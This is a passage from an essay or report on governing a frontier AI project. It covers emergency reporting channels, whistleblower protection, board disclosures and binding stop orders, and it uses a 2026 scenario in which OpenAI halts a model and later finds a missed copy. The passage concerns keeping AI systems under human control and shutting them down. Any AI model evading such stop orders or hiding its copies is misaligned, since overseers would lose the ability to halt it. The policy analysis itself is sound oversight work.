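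**A direct channel from technical teams** addresses the clearest failure in the 2026 timeline, in which junior staff had information weeks before leaders understood it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency system modelled on one that US intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the intelligence system cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disputes, she would copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical disagreement. The employee could stay anonymous by having a representative present the case, and could appeal.

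Legal protection for people who use such channels is uncertain. The law protects contractors, for example, when they report a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove before anything has gone wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even then, people would report only what they thought was worth reporting. The on-call staff at OpenAI found the message board on 27 June and thought the test could continue, so they might not have used an emergency line. Copying severe automatic alerts to the governing board's own experts would help, because nobody would have to decide to send them.

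The directors of 2023 lost much of their support while they stayed silent. If a board sent written reasons to the bodies that appointed it, perhaps within a day of a dismissal, those bodies could hear its case before the leader's allies had settled the matter. In a US government project, the reasons should go to the Senate as well as the president, who might be the person who wanted the leader to stay. A confidential annex could protect sources. Sending reasons would do little to calm employees, who would not see the annex, and it would give a hostile government early notice that it needed to replace the board. Member governments that disagreed about the leader might also leak whichever parts suited them.

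All these measures depend on people obeying the board. Congress could put **legal force behind a stop order** by making the board's decisions binding, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and also by making it a crime to continue a run after a stop order and protecting any employee who carried the order out. This would matter most for the person who halts the computers. In her design, the data centres would have no remote off switch, because an outside connection would make them less secure, so even the president would have to act through a designated member of staff. That employee could receive contradictory orders from the board and the president, and Congress should specify by statute which one to follow.

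Legal force would be least useful against a president who wanted the run to continue, since federal prosecutors work for him and he can pardon people convicted of federal crimes. It also takes time to stop a model that is already in use. OpenAI had every reason to cooperate after 20 July, but it did not stop all training and use of the model responsible until 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down a version it had missed from the same family. A board could not know whether anyone had obeyed its order without an up-to-date list of every copy and where it was running.
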